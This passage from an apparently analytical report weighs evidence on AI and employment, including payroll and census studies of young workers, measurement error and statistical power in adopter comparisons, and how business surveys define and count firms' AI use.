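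Lambert and Schindler found that the association between AI exposure and a falling share of junior hires disappears once they account for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues reran the analysis on the ADP data, that association grew stronger and the one with remote work faded. The two teams use different data and define junior staff differently, Lambert and Schindler by the seniority of the role and Brynjolfsson and colleagues by age. Nobody has yet shown which difference explains the conflicting results. The payroll gap also appears in jobs that people mostly can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

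The most serious challenge to this view is that differences in education may explain much of the gap. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the gap by at least half, and the remaining gap is too imprecisely estimated to distinguish from zero. Graduates may have struggled for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, and exposed occupations employ many of them. Alternatively, AI may be especially good at what people learn from textbooks, in which case holding education fixed removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates in their longer panel, about 18 and 9 points, as the ends of a range.

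These interpretations are hard to separate because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates. In occupations where at least 70 percent of workers have degrees, employment of young workers has fallen generally and exposure makes little difference, which fits a weak job market for graduates. But a weak graduate market would not explain why, among occupations where at most 30 percent have degrees, the most exposed have still shrunk while the least exposed have grown.

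The causes may also combine. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, by Rodgers and Kassens, examines five factors together, including falling demand for labour and rising demand for AI-related jobs. According to Higher Ed Dive, Rodgers and Kassens attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18-to-24-year-olds to employers' growing demand for AI skills. In that account, AI harms young people by raising the requirements for a first job rather than by doing the job in their place.

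### How well ADP's clients represent the country

Even if the payroll gap were correctly explained, its national size would still be unknown. Job titles are missing for about 30 percent of workers in the ADP data. Where possible, Brynjolfsson and colleagues fill in a missing title with the same worker's previous or next known occupation. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth falls by 12 percent with this step and by 8 percent without it.

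The panel also has few firms with fewer than ten employees, too many manufacturers and too many workers in exposed occupations. ADP corrects for such differences in its own monthly report on national employment. Brynjolfsson explains in *How representative is ADP employment data?* that the company adjusts its figures to match the national mix of industries, states and employer sizes, and to account for its clients, which tend to grow faster than other firms. The panel in the study of young workers is not adjusted in these ways.

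The panel also differs from the national workforce because it includes only firms that stayed with ADP throughout. Its employment grew by 6.3 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice the national rate of 3.1 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap among young workers when they include firms that joined or left. But if a graduate who would once have joined a large ADP client now joins a start-up that uses another payroll company, the data show the lost job but not its replacement.

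The researchers checked their results against national household surveys. The monthly Current Population Survey includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25, so the American Community Survey, a much larger annual survey with results up to 2024, is a better comparison. In the ADP data, employment of young workers grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, it grew only 2.2 points less, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more.

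The national survey thus rules out a gap as large as ADP's for those years. Restricting the survey to full-time employees, as in the ADP panel, barely changes the result. The Census Bureau revised the survey's population weights in 2024, which complicates comparisons over time. Without the weights, the gap rises to 4.7 points, still far below 13.2.

The two sources agree much better in some industries than in others. In professional services, information and finance, young workers in the most exposed jobs lag by 23.1 points in the ADP data and 21.3 in the survey. In education, health and public administration, they lag by 7.4 points in the ADP data but lead by 24.5 in the survey. The decline in white-collar industries is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to ADP's clients, but the 19 percent shortfall should not be applied to the whole country. The survey data stop in 2024, so this comparison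 cannot show how far the national gap has widened since then.

### Government records of hiring

Government administrative records are not limited to one payroll company's clients. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, uses records that link workers to their employers. The records include age and industry but not occupation, so Tucker measures the AI exposure of each industry in each state, which means an accountant and a cleaner at the same firm count as equally exposed.

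After statistical adjustment, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the most exposed fifth of these industry and state combinations over the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release. It remained stable in less exposed industries. Reduced hiring was the main cause of the decline, as in the ADP data. The association between exposure and fewer young workers appears in most sectors.

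The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but it compares new hires with existing staff, and the number of young staff had shrunk. The same rate therefore represented fewer hires. A group of 100 workers with a hiring rate of 20 percent gains 20 recruits a year, but if the group shrinks to 88, it needs only about 18 to reach the same rate.

Tucker finds that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, and that some measures dropped abruptly for young workers compared with older workers in the same industries. This is better evidence of a break at that date than the gradual decline in the payroll data. But the response was so quick that it is open to Iscenko and Curto Millet's objection that employers had no time to reorganise. Hiring freezes in anticipation of AI would fit the timing, but employment records do not include employers' reasons.

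Tucker also finds some signs of earlier shifts around the start of the pandemic, and estimates that changes in interest rates may account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young workers' employment by mid-2025. The estimate does not show that AI caused the rest.

Neither Tucker nor Brynjolfsson and colleagues can observe which employers use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard could do so in Denmark, and they found that workplaces that encouraged chatbot use accounted for less than a quarter of a similar decline among young workers.

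## The view that the instruments would miss displacement

A study may find no job losses because AI caused none, or because its data could not have revealed them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list four problems with comparing firms that adopt AI to firms that don't, a list they credit to Bharat Chandar and Bouke Klein Teeselink. Firms choose whether to adopt, so adopters may differ from other firms in ways unrelated to AI. Researchers measure adoption poorly. Firms may change their hiring before they adopt. AI may also affect firms that never use it. Meng and Chen add that many employment estimates are too imprecise to rule out losses as large as current AI use could cause.

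*Position: Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem* (2026) states the view more broadly, arguing that economists imperfectly measure not only adoption and intensity but also outcomes such as hours, earnings and job changes. The commentator Dave Friedman goes further, writing that the stability in the Yale Budget Lab's analysis probably reflects a failure of measurement. His main complaint is that fixed job categories can't show how AI alters the tasks within a job. That is true, but tasks can change without work being lost, and the Danish survey recorded many such changes at workplaces whose total hours held steady.

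The argument's strength depends on how large each error could be. Some errors would shrink an estimate by a third, while others could hide a loss of any size.

### Adopters counted as non-adopters

Suppose that 34 percent of firms use AI but only 7 percent report it, a gap that differences in question wording could produce. If no firm reports AI use falsely, everyone in the adopter group belongs there. The other 93 percent of firms, however, include the 27 percent that use AI without reporting it. About 29 percent of the supposed non-adopters (27 divided by 93) are therefore adopters. The effect of such errors follows a simple formula:

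*estimated effect = true effect × (share of true adopters among firms that report use − their share among firms that do not)*

Here the bracket equals 1 − 0.29, or 0.71. If AI had cut employment at adopting firms by 10 percent, the study would show a cut of about 7 percent. Even a survey that finds only a fifth of adopters would not reduce a large effect to zero. Researchers who knew the true adoption rate could correct the estimate by dividing it by 0.71, which would widen the confidence interval in the same proportion.

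The error becomes more serious as AI spreads. If 90 percent of firms used AI but only 50 percent reported it, four in five of the firms counted as non-adopters would be adopters, and the same 10 percent effect would be measured as 2 percent.

These calculations assume that reporting errors are unrelated to how a firm is doing. Meng and Chen say nobody has established this for the measures they use. If managers at growing firms are more likely to notice or mention AI, the adopter group will contain too many growing firms. The estimate could then show no job losses, or even a gain, where AI had cut jobs.

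Identifying adopters from other data produces different errors. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (2026), Chandar and Klein Teeselink infer adoption from advertisements for jobs that involve using generative AI. This method covers firms in 41 countries, but Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that advertisements capture the use of general tools such as chatbots. The accounting firm in the earlier example would count as a non-adopter because it gave its existing staff a chatbot and advertised no jobs. Researchers can't use even this method with ADP's payroll data, because ADP removes its clients' names before sharing the records.

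### Adopters that barely use AI

A firm where one person occasionally drafts an email with a chatbot counts as an adopter, but it has no reason to change its staffing. Suppose only one adopter in five uses AI enough to change its staffing, and employment at those firms falls by 10 percent. The average effect across all adopters is then 2 percent. The reporting errors described above would reduce the measured effect to 0.71 times 2, or 1.4 percent.

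That result depends on who reports AI use. If light and heavy users are equally likely to report it, the study would show an effect of 1.4 percent. But in this example heavy users make up 6.8 percent of all firms (a fifth of 34), close to the 7 percent that report using AI. If they were the ones answering yes, the study would show nearly the full 10 percent. A narrowly worded question that produces a low adoption rate could therefore detect job losses better than a broad one.

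In the Danish data, daily use was only 21 percentage points higher at workplaces with the fullest employer support than at those where employers did nothing. If daily use reduced the labour needed from each daily user by 10 percent, and less frequent use had no effect, total hours at the two kinds of workplace would differ by about 2.1 percent. This is barely more than the 2 percent that Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out when they compare workplaces that encourage chatbots with the rest. Their null result is strong evidence against large cuts across whole workplaces, but weaker evidence against cuts limited to the work of frequent users.

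Meng and Chen use survey estimates that U.S. workers spent between 4.1 and 6.3 percent of their hours using generative AI from late 2024 to mid-2026. At that level of use, even a substantial effect per hour of AI use would reduce total employment only slightly.

### Estimates too imprecise to detect a plausible loss

Suppose a study of adopting firms reports a 95 percent confidence interval from an 8 percent fall in employment to a 5 percent rise. The interval is 13 points wide and extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of its midpoint, so the standard error is about 3.3 points.

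Researchers often judge such a study by its minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that would produce a statistically significant result 80 percent of the time. It equals about 2.8 standard errors, or 9 percent here. The study would detect a true effect of 6.5 percent about half the time, and one of 3 percent only about 15 percent of the time.

The table combines this standard error with the two earlier examples. In each row, AI has reduced employment by 10 percent at the firms that use it heavily. All the figures are invented for illustration.

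| What the study can observe | Average estimate | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm's use of AI, with all adopters using it heavily | 10% | 85% |
| Only some adopters, all of them heavy users | 7.1% | 57% |
| Only some adopters, a fifth of them heavy users | 1.4% | 7% |

Even if AI had no effect, random variation would produce a significant result 5 percent of the time. A study like the one in the last row would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether AI had cut jobs at heavy users.

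Adding observations does not always make smaller effects detectable. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) adapts the formula for the smallest detectable effect to data that fall into groups, such as countries whose labour markets move together. The result then depends on the number of independent groups. The design it examines has the equivalent of 2.3 such groups, which raises the multiplier from 2.8 to nearly 9. The smallest effect this design can detect is 2.13, more than four times the reported estimate of 0.47.

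The Current Population Survey, the US household survey, samples few workers in some narrow groups. In a typical month, it includes between 30 and 63 customer service representatives aged 22 to 25, and a similar number of software developers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that employment estimates for such groups commonly jump by 20 percent or more from one month to the next.

Chance alone can produce jumps of that size. The random error in a count is roughly its square root, so a count of 36 young developers has an error of about 6, or 17 percent. Comparing two separate counts of 36 raises the error to about 24 percent. Pooling 12 months of data on each side of the comparison would reduce it to about 7 percent if every interview were with a new person. Even then, the number of young developers would have to change by about 19 percent for the survey to have an 80 percent chance of detecting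 the change. That is as large as the shortfall among all exposed young workers in the ADP data. The actual error is larger, because the survey interviews the same households several times.

Households that don't respond reduce the sample further. They can also bias the results, for example if young people without work are harder to reach, and a larger sample would not correct that bias.

Comparing broad groups of occupations gives more precise estimates, but Meng and Chen find that these still cannot rule out full displacement, in which every hour saved becomes an hour of lost employment. They measure the change in employment per unit of working time spent using AI. Under full displacement, this response would be 0.36, so an occupation that spent 10 percent of its hours using AI would lose about 3.6 percent of its jobs. Their re-estimate of the Yale Budget Lab's comparison cannot rule out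 a response as large as 0.39. Another comparison, based on earlier work by Chandar, cannot rule out one as large as 0.45, where full displacement would be 0.35.

These limits are consistent with job losses equal to all the time AI saved, but not with much larger losses. If 4.1 to 6.3 percent of hours are spent with AI, a response of 0.39 would mean that employment fell by roughly 1.6 to 2.5 percent. This upper limit assumes, among other things, that AI has not affected jobs in occupations that don't use it.

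The Budget Lab comparison comes close to ruling out full conversion of saved time into lost jobs. Meng and Chen assume that hours of AI use rise in proportion to each occupation's measured exposure. If hours rose just over 10 percent more steeply, the comparison would rule out full conversion. A separate analysis of 686 occupations, using a government survey of employers, is further from ruling it out. Its standard error would have to fall by 51 to 64 percent, which would normally take four to eight times as much independent data.

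### Headcounts that respond slowly

Employers who stop replacing leavers reduce their staff only as fast as people leave. Consider a firm with 1,000 employees where a fifth of the staff leave each year. It normally hires 200 replacements a year, but after adopting AI it cuts hiring by 10 percent. With hiring and departures spread evenly over time, the fall in headcount is:

*fall in headcount = cut in hiring × (1 − e^(−turnover × years))*

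With turnover of 0.2, an immediate and lasting 10 percent fall in hiring lowers headcount by 1.8 percent after one year, 3.3 percent after two and 6.3 percent after five. The fall in headcount eventually reaches the full 10 percent. A study of headcount with a standard error of 3.3 points would probably miss the change for several years.

The delay is shorter for young workers because they age out of their group as well as leave their jobs. If 45 percent of a firm's youngest employees leave or age out each year, the same cut in hiring reduces the size of that group by 3.6 percent within a year. This is one reason to expect any effect to appear first among the young.

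*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study from the Danish central bank, found that employment responded gradually to AI adoption. After two years, firms that began using AI in 2023 were 6 percent further below their previous employment path than non-adopters, and by late 2025 they were 11 percent further below. A study that ended after two years would have found little more than half of the later gap. The gap came from reduced hiring and was still too small to affect employment across the Danish economy.

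New firms add another delay in the United States. The government's monthly payroll survey covers more than 600,000 workplaces, but a new workplace can't enter the sample until at least a year after hiring its first employee. According to *Measuring Payroll Employment* (Decker 2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics fills the gap with a model based largely on about five years of past data. The model's forecasts accounted for more than 70 percent of the private job growth initially published for 2025.

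If start-ups now hire fewer people because they use AI, a forecast based on earlier start-ups would count jobs that don't exist. The error would be temporary, since the bureau corrects its totals every year using unemployment insurance records that cover nearly all employees. Starting with the January 2026 figures, the bureau also adds current information from existing workplaces to its forecasting model. Decker considers the survey highly accurate overall, though recent corrections have been larger than usual. The delay is a reason for caution about the latest monthly figures, but large losses could not go undetected for long.

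### People who have left the sample

A survey of employed people can't measure what happened to those who lost their jobs. Suppose AI eliminates 50 of the 1,000 jobs in an occupation, and the other 950 workers keep their jobs at the same pay. A study of those still employed would find no change in their earnings, even though the occupation's total earnings had fallen.

The average could even rise. If the 50 people who left had earned $30,000 each and those who stayed earned $50,000, average pay would increase from $49,000 to $50,000. A researcher might conclude that AI had raised pay by 2 percent.

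Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether changes in the mix of employees were hiding pay cuts by following people who stayed with the same employer. These workers' inflation-adjusted base pay grew more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI, at all ages. The differences were small compared with the employment gap among young workers, so the changing mix probably did not hide a large pay cut.

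The error is most serious for studies of individual chatbot users, including the Danish estimates for people who use chatbots every day. The Danish records of total hours at each workplace don't have this error.

### Losses outside the comparison

Comparing adopters with non-adopters removes any loss that both groups share. Suppose adopters employ 40 percent of all workers and lose 5 percent of their jobs because of AI, while other firms lose 3 percent. The comparison shows only the difference, 2 percentage points. Multiplying that by the adopters' share of the workforce gives a national loss of 0.8 percent, but the true loss is 3.8 percent (0.4 times 5, plus 0.6 times 3).

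The comparison can put an upper limit on reporting errors but not on this missing intercept. The gap would still be 2 percentage points if adopters lost 22 percent of their jobs and non-adopters lost 20 percent. Only evidence from outside the comparison, such as a fall in total employment in exposed occupations, could reveal such a loss.

A job loss on that scale would be hard to miss in national totals, but a loss of 1 or 2 percent could go unnoticed because interest rates, migration and consumer spending also affect employment. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, points out that totals could also hide pockets of disruption. Unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, but that increase has several possible causes.

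Employers can also reduce staff before they adopt AI. Suppose a firm that expects to automate some of its work reduces its staff by 30 in the year before adoption and by 20 in the year after. A comparison that starts on the date of adoption counts only the later 20.

Adjusting for the pre-trend can increase the error. A researcher may assume that the earlier fall of 30 jobs would have continued at the same rate without AI. The later fall of 20 then looks like a gain of 10 jobs, even though AI caused the loss of all 50. But the same records would fit a firm that was shrinking for unrelated reasons, and a researcher can't tell the two cases apart from employment data alone.

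Hiring freezes at firms that never adopt AI would be another shared loss. But the executives in the four-country survey expected AI to lower employment by only 0.7 percent over three years, so there is little reason to think they had already made large cuts.

### People who do not know or do not say

Asking people why a job was lost doesn't require a comparison group, but someone has to know the answer. Suppose AI eliminates 100 jobs, 20 through dismissals and 80 through vacancies that employers never advertise. A survey of dismissed workers could find at most 20 of these losses. If half of those workers don't know why they were dismissed, the survey would find only 10.

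Managers know more about their own decisions, but they may not know what would have happened without AI. A manager who approved fewer vacancies after a productive year may never have connected that decision with AI. Others may describe a cut as restructuring because blaming AI could alarm the remaining staff.

People can also blame AI for job losses it didn't cause. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average American worker sees a 20 percent chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. The figure applies whether or not workers use the technology themselves, so the fear can't come only from direct experience. Someone who expects AI to take their job may blame it for an ordinary layoff. The number of reported cases could therefore be too high or too low.

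### Why hidden losses cannot be assumed

The main reply to this view is that an effect may not exist just because a study could have missed it. A confidence interval from an 8 percent fall to a 5 percent rise is as compatible with a 4 percent gain as with a 7 percent loss, since both are the same distance from its midpoint. Someone who cites the interval as a reason to suspect hidden losses needs separate evidence that the true figure is near the lower end.

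Several of the same problems can also exaggerate job losses. A company in financial trouble may adopt AI to save money and dismiss staff it would have dismissed anyway. Adopting firms may also lose workers to their competitors, which widens the employment gap between adopters and other firms without reducing total employment. Correcting only one error can make the estimate worse. If one error hides 3 lost jobs per 100 and another adds 2 that AI did not eliminate, the estimate is 1 too low, but correcting only the exaggeration leaves it 3 too low. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* demonstrates this problem for measures of AI activity, where biases in opposite directions can partly cancel out.

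Chandar and Klein Teeselink do not find large hidden job losses in their own study. They use 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records to compare the foreign affiliates of companies that adopt AI with similar affiliates of other companies. This reduces the problem that firms choose whether to adopt, because a parent company's decision is less likely to be a response to one affiliate's staffing problems.

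The junior share of the workforce fell at affiliates of adopting companies, but mainly because senior employment grew. Chandar and Klein Teeselink also find tentative signs of modest growth in total employment. Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026) reports that senior staff at adopting companies rose 6.7 percent over five years, while junior staff fell 3 percent. At those rates, a company that started with 60 senior and 40 junior employees would end with about 64 and 39. The junior share would drop from 40 to 38 percent while the total rose by almost 3 people. Someone looking only at the share could mistake most of that drop for displacement.

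The study gives reason to doubt that better comparisons will always uncover larger job losses. However, classifying companies by their job advertisements still misses some adopters, and the comparison would not detect a job loss common to both groups of affiliates.

Past cases are another reason for caution. In a report for Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory recall that a prominent study once classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to being moved abroad, but employment in most of them was still growing healthily a decade later. Job losses that a technology or trade makes possible do not always happen. Even with many years of data, economists still disagree about how many jobs industrial robots and Chinese imports eliminated.

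Better records would let researchers test some of the explanations for why job losses have not appeared in the data. For example, linking the Census Bureau's survey of AI use to wage records would show what happened to employees at firms that report using AI. Goldschlag describes broad support for improving the measurement of AI. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration asks the main statistical agencies to study AI's effect on work. The plan and two bills in Congress would bring this research together in a single hub.

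Wider use of AI would also make existing data more informative. If the share of working hours spent with AI tripled in every occupation and the household data gave the same employment estimate with the same precision, Meng and Chen's upper limit of 0.39 would fall to 0.13. That would be well below the 0.36 expected if all saved time became lost employment. Imprecision could then no longer explain why a loss on that scale had not appeared.

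## What firm surveys count as using AI

In late 2025, estimates of AI use among American firms ranged from about 10 percent to 78 percent. The surveys differ in their questions, their respondents and the weight they give large firms. Any study comparing firms that use AI with those that don't has to rely on one of the surveys' definitions of use.

### The Census Bureau's changing question

The Census Bureau divides the BTOS sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six panels and contacts one panel every two weeks. From September 2023, it asked each business whether it had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services", and gave examples such as machine learning and voice recognition. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7 percent of firms said yes at first, and about 10 percent did by late 2025.

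The bureau deliberately worded the question narrowly to count significant uses of AI rather than simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to Allen and the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). But when its staff interviewed respondents, they found that the question also missed uses that mattered to the business. In *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, the payments company Ramp quotes the bureau's explanation that some respondents thought the question did not apply to them because they did not see their business as a producer of goods or services. Others answered no and then described using AI for hiring, accounting or project management.

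In November 2025 the bureau began asking instead whether a business used AI "in any of its business functions," and the rate jumped from about 10 to 17 percent. Actual use is very unlikely to have grown that much so quickly, since the next 7-point rise under the new wording took about eleven months.

The change had the largest proportional effect in industries where the old question was easiest to understand. Allen reports that the rate in manufacturing rose by 159 percent, which implies a rise from under 5 percent to about 12 percent. In professional services, such as law and consulting, it rose by 47 percent, from about 23 percent to 33 percent. A factory manager knows what the factory produces, and could correctly have answered no to the old question if only the office staff used AI. For a consultant, writing a report with AI is part of producing the service.

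The new question also broke the time series. Ramp reports that a Census economist who worked on the survey opposed the change because the bureau could no longer track growth from 2023 onward. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, gives the example of a chart that the investment firm Apollo published in September 2025, which showed AI use among firms with 250 or more employees slipping from about 14 to 12 percent. The bureau dropped the old question two months later, so nobody can tell whether the dip would have lasted. Under the new question, the rate for these firms rose from around 30 percent in February 2026 to 41 percent in October.

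The bureau changed the wording again in October 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". The bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and tells respondents that this was formerly called AI. It also gives new examples, including marketing, coding and customer service. These could affect the answers more than the new name does, since they might remind respondents of uses they would otherwise forget.

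So far the second rewording has made no visible difference. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives a national rate of 24.6 percent in the last survey before the change, then 24.2 and 25.0 percent in the next two. The last figure covers the two weeks to 1 November 2026. A small effect would be hard to see because consecutive surveys go to different panels of firms. In early 2026, the rate fell from 18.9 to 17.5 percent between consecutive surveys, although the question had not changed.

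### A prediction from European firms

Before the first rewording of the BTOS question, researchers had puzzled over why more than a third of American workers said they used AI when only 5 to 7 percent of firms did. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) argue that the question was mainly responsible, citing Europe's main firm survey, which covers 32 countries and asks about AI differently.

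The European survey asks whether the firm uses any of eight technologies, such as speech recognition, image recognition and software that generates language. It also asks which of seven purposes, including production, the firm uses them for. According to Brookings' *Mind the gap* (2026), a summary of the paper, about 20 percent of EU firms used AI for at least one purpose in 2025, but only 4 percent used it for production.

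The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), by the same researchers, reports what else firms use AI for. Among EU firms that use AI, 35 percent use it for marketing and sales, 31 percent for organising business processes and 23 percent for accounting. Only 21 percent use it for production, so a question limited to production would miss roughly four in five of these firms.

Bick and colleagues used the European pattern to estimate how many American firms use AI for any purpose. In European countries, the rate for any purpose is on average about five times the rate for production. About 7 percent of American firms reported using AI in production in early 2025, and the European relationship between the two rates predicts that 34 percent used it for some purpose. That estimate is close to the share of American workers who reported using AI, and it would put the United States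 roughly level with the Netherlands.

The prediction was too high when tested against the new BTOS question. By October 2025 the American rate for production had reached 10 percent, from which the same method predicts 45.4 percent for any purpose. The rate under the new question was 17 percent. Broadening the question from production to all business functions therefore multiplied the rate by 1.7, not by about five, and closed only a fifth of the gap between 10 and 45 percent.

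Firm size explains little of the difference. The European survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but dropping such firms from the BTOS hardly changes the American rate. Bick and colleagues think the list of eight technologies may matter more, because a manager who answers no to a general question about AI might say yes when asked about speech recognition. They point out that the Census Bureau has found higher rates when it asks more detailed questions. In its most recent set of detailed questions, workers used AI for some task at 23 percent of firms, which is more than 17 percent but only about half of 45 percent.

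The European ratio may also not apply to the American question. A European firm that uses AI for advertising can report it under marketing, but an American firm was asked only about producing goods or services and might have answered yes because advertising helps it sell them. The old BTOS rate would then already include some uses that Europeans report elsewhere, and the predictions of 34 and 45 percent would be too high. Giving a random half of the BTOS sample the European list would help separate these explanations.

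The BTOS probably still misses some firms that the European survey would count. American firms appeared slightly less likely to use AI than EU firms (17 percent compared with 20 percent), but in early 2026 American workers were more likely than European workers to say they used it for their jobs (43 percent compared with 32 percent).

### Counting firms or counting their workers

The same survey answers can produce an adoption rate twice as high when firms are weighted by employment instead of counted equally. Suppose an economy has 90 firms with 5 workers each and 10 firms with 500 workers each, and that 15 percent of the small firms and 40 percent of the large ones use AI. Then 17.5 percent of firms use AI, but those that do employ about 2,068 of the economy's 5,450 workers, so the employment-weighted rate is 38 percent.

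The second figure, 38 percent, is the share of workers employed at firms that report using AI, not the share of workers who use it themselves. A firm with 500 workers adds all 500 to the employment-weighted rate even if only one of them uses AI.

The real American figures differ in the same way. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analyse a supplement of AI questions that the Census Bureau added to the BTOS between November 2025 and February 2026. They find that 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function between November and January, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. At very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the rate was between 50 and 60 percent.

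By October 2026, adoption ranged from 21 percent among firms with five to nine employees to 41 percent among those with 250 or more, according to Willison's averages. Weighted by Allen's figures for employment at firms of each size, the overall rate was about 34 percent. The true figure is probably higher, because the largest firms in the top group are likely to use AI more than the others in that group.

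The AI use rate is 18 percent in the Census Bureau's BTOS and 78 percent in the Survey of Business Uncertainty, the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives. Weighting the BTOS answers by employment raises its rate only to 32 percent. Weighting therefore explains less of the gap than Allen suggests, and the remaining 46 points must have other causes.

One cause may be what respondents think counts as AI. In the executive survey, 78 percent of the workforce was at firms that used AI. That includes 54 percent at firms that used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and 24 percent at firms that used only other kinds of AI. Allen also suggests that BTOS respondents may think only substantial use counts, even with the new wording, and that senior leaders may feel pressure to say their firms use AI.

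Executives may also know more about their firm's AI use than whoever fills in the BTOS form. In late 2025, about 10 to 11 percent of BTOS respondents said they did not know whether their firm used AI. If all of those firms used it, the national rate would rise from 18 to about 29 percent. Respondents who don't know could therefore explain some of the gap, but respondents who wrongly answer no may be a larger problem.

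Survey respondents are likely to misreport their firm's AI use when workers adopt a tool on their own. In *Discussion of "Mind the Gap"* (2026), Demirer compares AI with the personal computer, which some employees in the early 1980s smuggled into their offices and claimed as "paperweights and office supplies." In one survey that Demirer cites, 78 percent of AI users brought their own tools to work. Allen doubts that hidden use still explains much of the difference between surveys, because executives report such high rates of AI use. But an executive's answer is weak evidence of what a BTOS respondent at another firm knows.

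Payment records measure AI adoption without relying on what a respondent knows or how a question is worded. In December 2025, 46.6 percent of the businesses in Ramp's data paid for an AI product or service. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that the share was above half by September 2026. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms, though. The records also miss free tools and don't show whether anyone uses the subscriptions a firm pays for.

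The table compares these estimates. All of them date from late 2025, except that the supplement's reference period runs into January 2026.

| Source | What counts as use | What the rate describes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS, old question | AI in producing goods or services | Firms | About 10% |
| BTOS, new question | AI in any business function | Firms | 17% |
| BTOS supplement | AI in any business function | Firms, weighted by employment | 32% |
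| Ramp | Paying for an AI product or service | Businesses in Ramp's data | 47% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Large language models | Firms, weighted by employment | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Any AI | Firms, weighted by employment | 78% |

### What firms said about tasks and staff

The supplement adds to the regular BTOS questions by asking what firms use AI for and what has changed as a result. About 117,000 businesses responded. Among those using AI, 52 percent used it in sales and marketing, 45 percent in strategy and business development, and 41 percent in IT. Most used it in three or fewer of the 15 functions listed. The most common task for generative AI was writing or editing, at 85 percent, followed by searching for information at 50 percent.

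The supplement also provides evidence that a firm's use of AI differs from its workers' use. Workers used AI for some task at 23 percent of firms, but only 18 percent of firms used it in a business function. At least 5 percent of firms therefore had workers using AI without reporting that the business did. Bonney and colleagues also find firms that have adopted AI but report no use in their workers' tasks.

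Tabarrok reports that 64 percent of adopters had changed nothing about their business to use AI, while 15 percent had trained staff and another 15 percent had built new workflows. Just over 1 percent had hired anyone with AI skills, which is a reason to doubt that job advertisements can identify most adopters.

AI had enhanced work that employees already did at 44 percent of adopting firms, taken over an employee's task at 10 percent, and introduced a new task at 11 percent. Bonney and colleagues put the share for enhancing existing work at 91 percent, probably because they leave out firms that reported no effect on tasks.

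Where AI had taken over tasks, it had usually taken over only a small number. The share of these firms reporting a large number rose from 2.4 to 7.1 percent in two years. But only 18 percent of American firms use AI, and only 10 percent of those had handed over any tasks, so the 7.1 percent amounts to about one American firm in 800.

The supplement also asked how AI had affected the business's total employment over the previous six months. Of the firms, 2.3 percent reported an increase, 2.0 percent a decrease and 95.7 percent no change. These percentages appear to describe only firms that use AI, because in the first supplement, two years earlier, 5.4 percent reported a change when only about 5 percent of all firms used AI. If the percentages do refer to users, about 0.4 percent of all American firms said that AI had reduced their staff.

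Tabarrok regards the supplement as unusually direct evidence that AI has had little effect on employment so far. Like the four-country executive survey, it is strong evidence that few firms had knowingly cut staff because of AI. Similar shares of firms reported increases and decreases, but this doesn't show that the gains and losses cancel out, because the published answers give only the direction of the change. If every firm with an increase added one job and every firm with a decrease cut ten, far more jobs would be lost than gained. The accounting firm that never hired its trainee might also answer "no change".

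Staff decreases were more common at firms that used AI in more functions or had invested more in training, workflows and technology. Once Bonney and colleagues accounted for these differences, the use of AI in workers' tasks had no significant link to decreases. This fits the idea that firms cut jobs after reorganising around AI, rather than when employees start using a chatbot. But firms that were already planning to shrink may also invest in AI.

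### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

A firm gives the same answer to the BTOS whether it has one chatbot user or 200. The adoption rate will therefore level off as more firms gain their first user, even if AI use keeps growing. A yes answer also doesn't identify which employees use AI.

The answers are also a poor record of when adoption began. Each firm receives only four or five surveys over a year, so there is no starting date for most firms that were already using AI when they entered the sample. A different employee may fill in the form each time, so a firm could seem to adopt or abandon AI because the new respondent knows more or less than the last one. These apparent changes stay in the data because the Census Bureau does not edit the answers, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*. Such errors usually make the estimated effects of adoption look smaller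 than they are.

About 90 percent of firms did not respond to the supplement, and even a modest difference in response rates between AI users and non-users could distort the measured adoption rate. Suppose 25 percent of firms use AI, and 8 percent of users respond, compared with 12 percent of non-users. For every 100 firms contacted, 2 users and 9 non-users would respond, and the survey would show an adoption rate of 18 percent. If users were more likely to respond than non-users, the survey would overstate adoption. The bureau adjusts for non-response, but an adjustment based on known characteristics such as size and industry can't correct for different response rates among users and non-users that are otherwise alike.

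## How much working time involves AI

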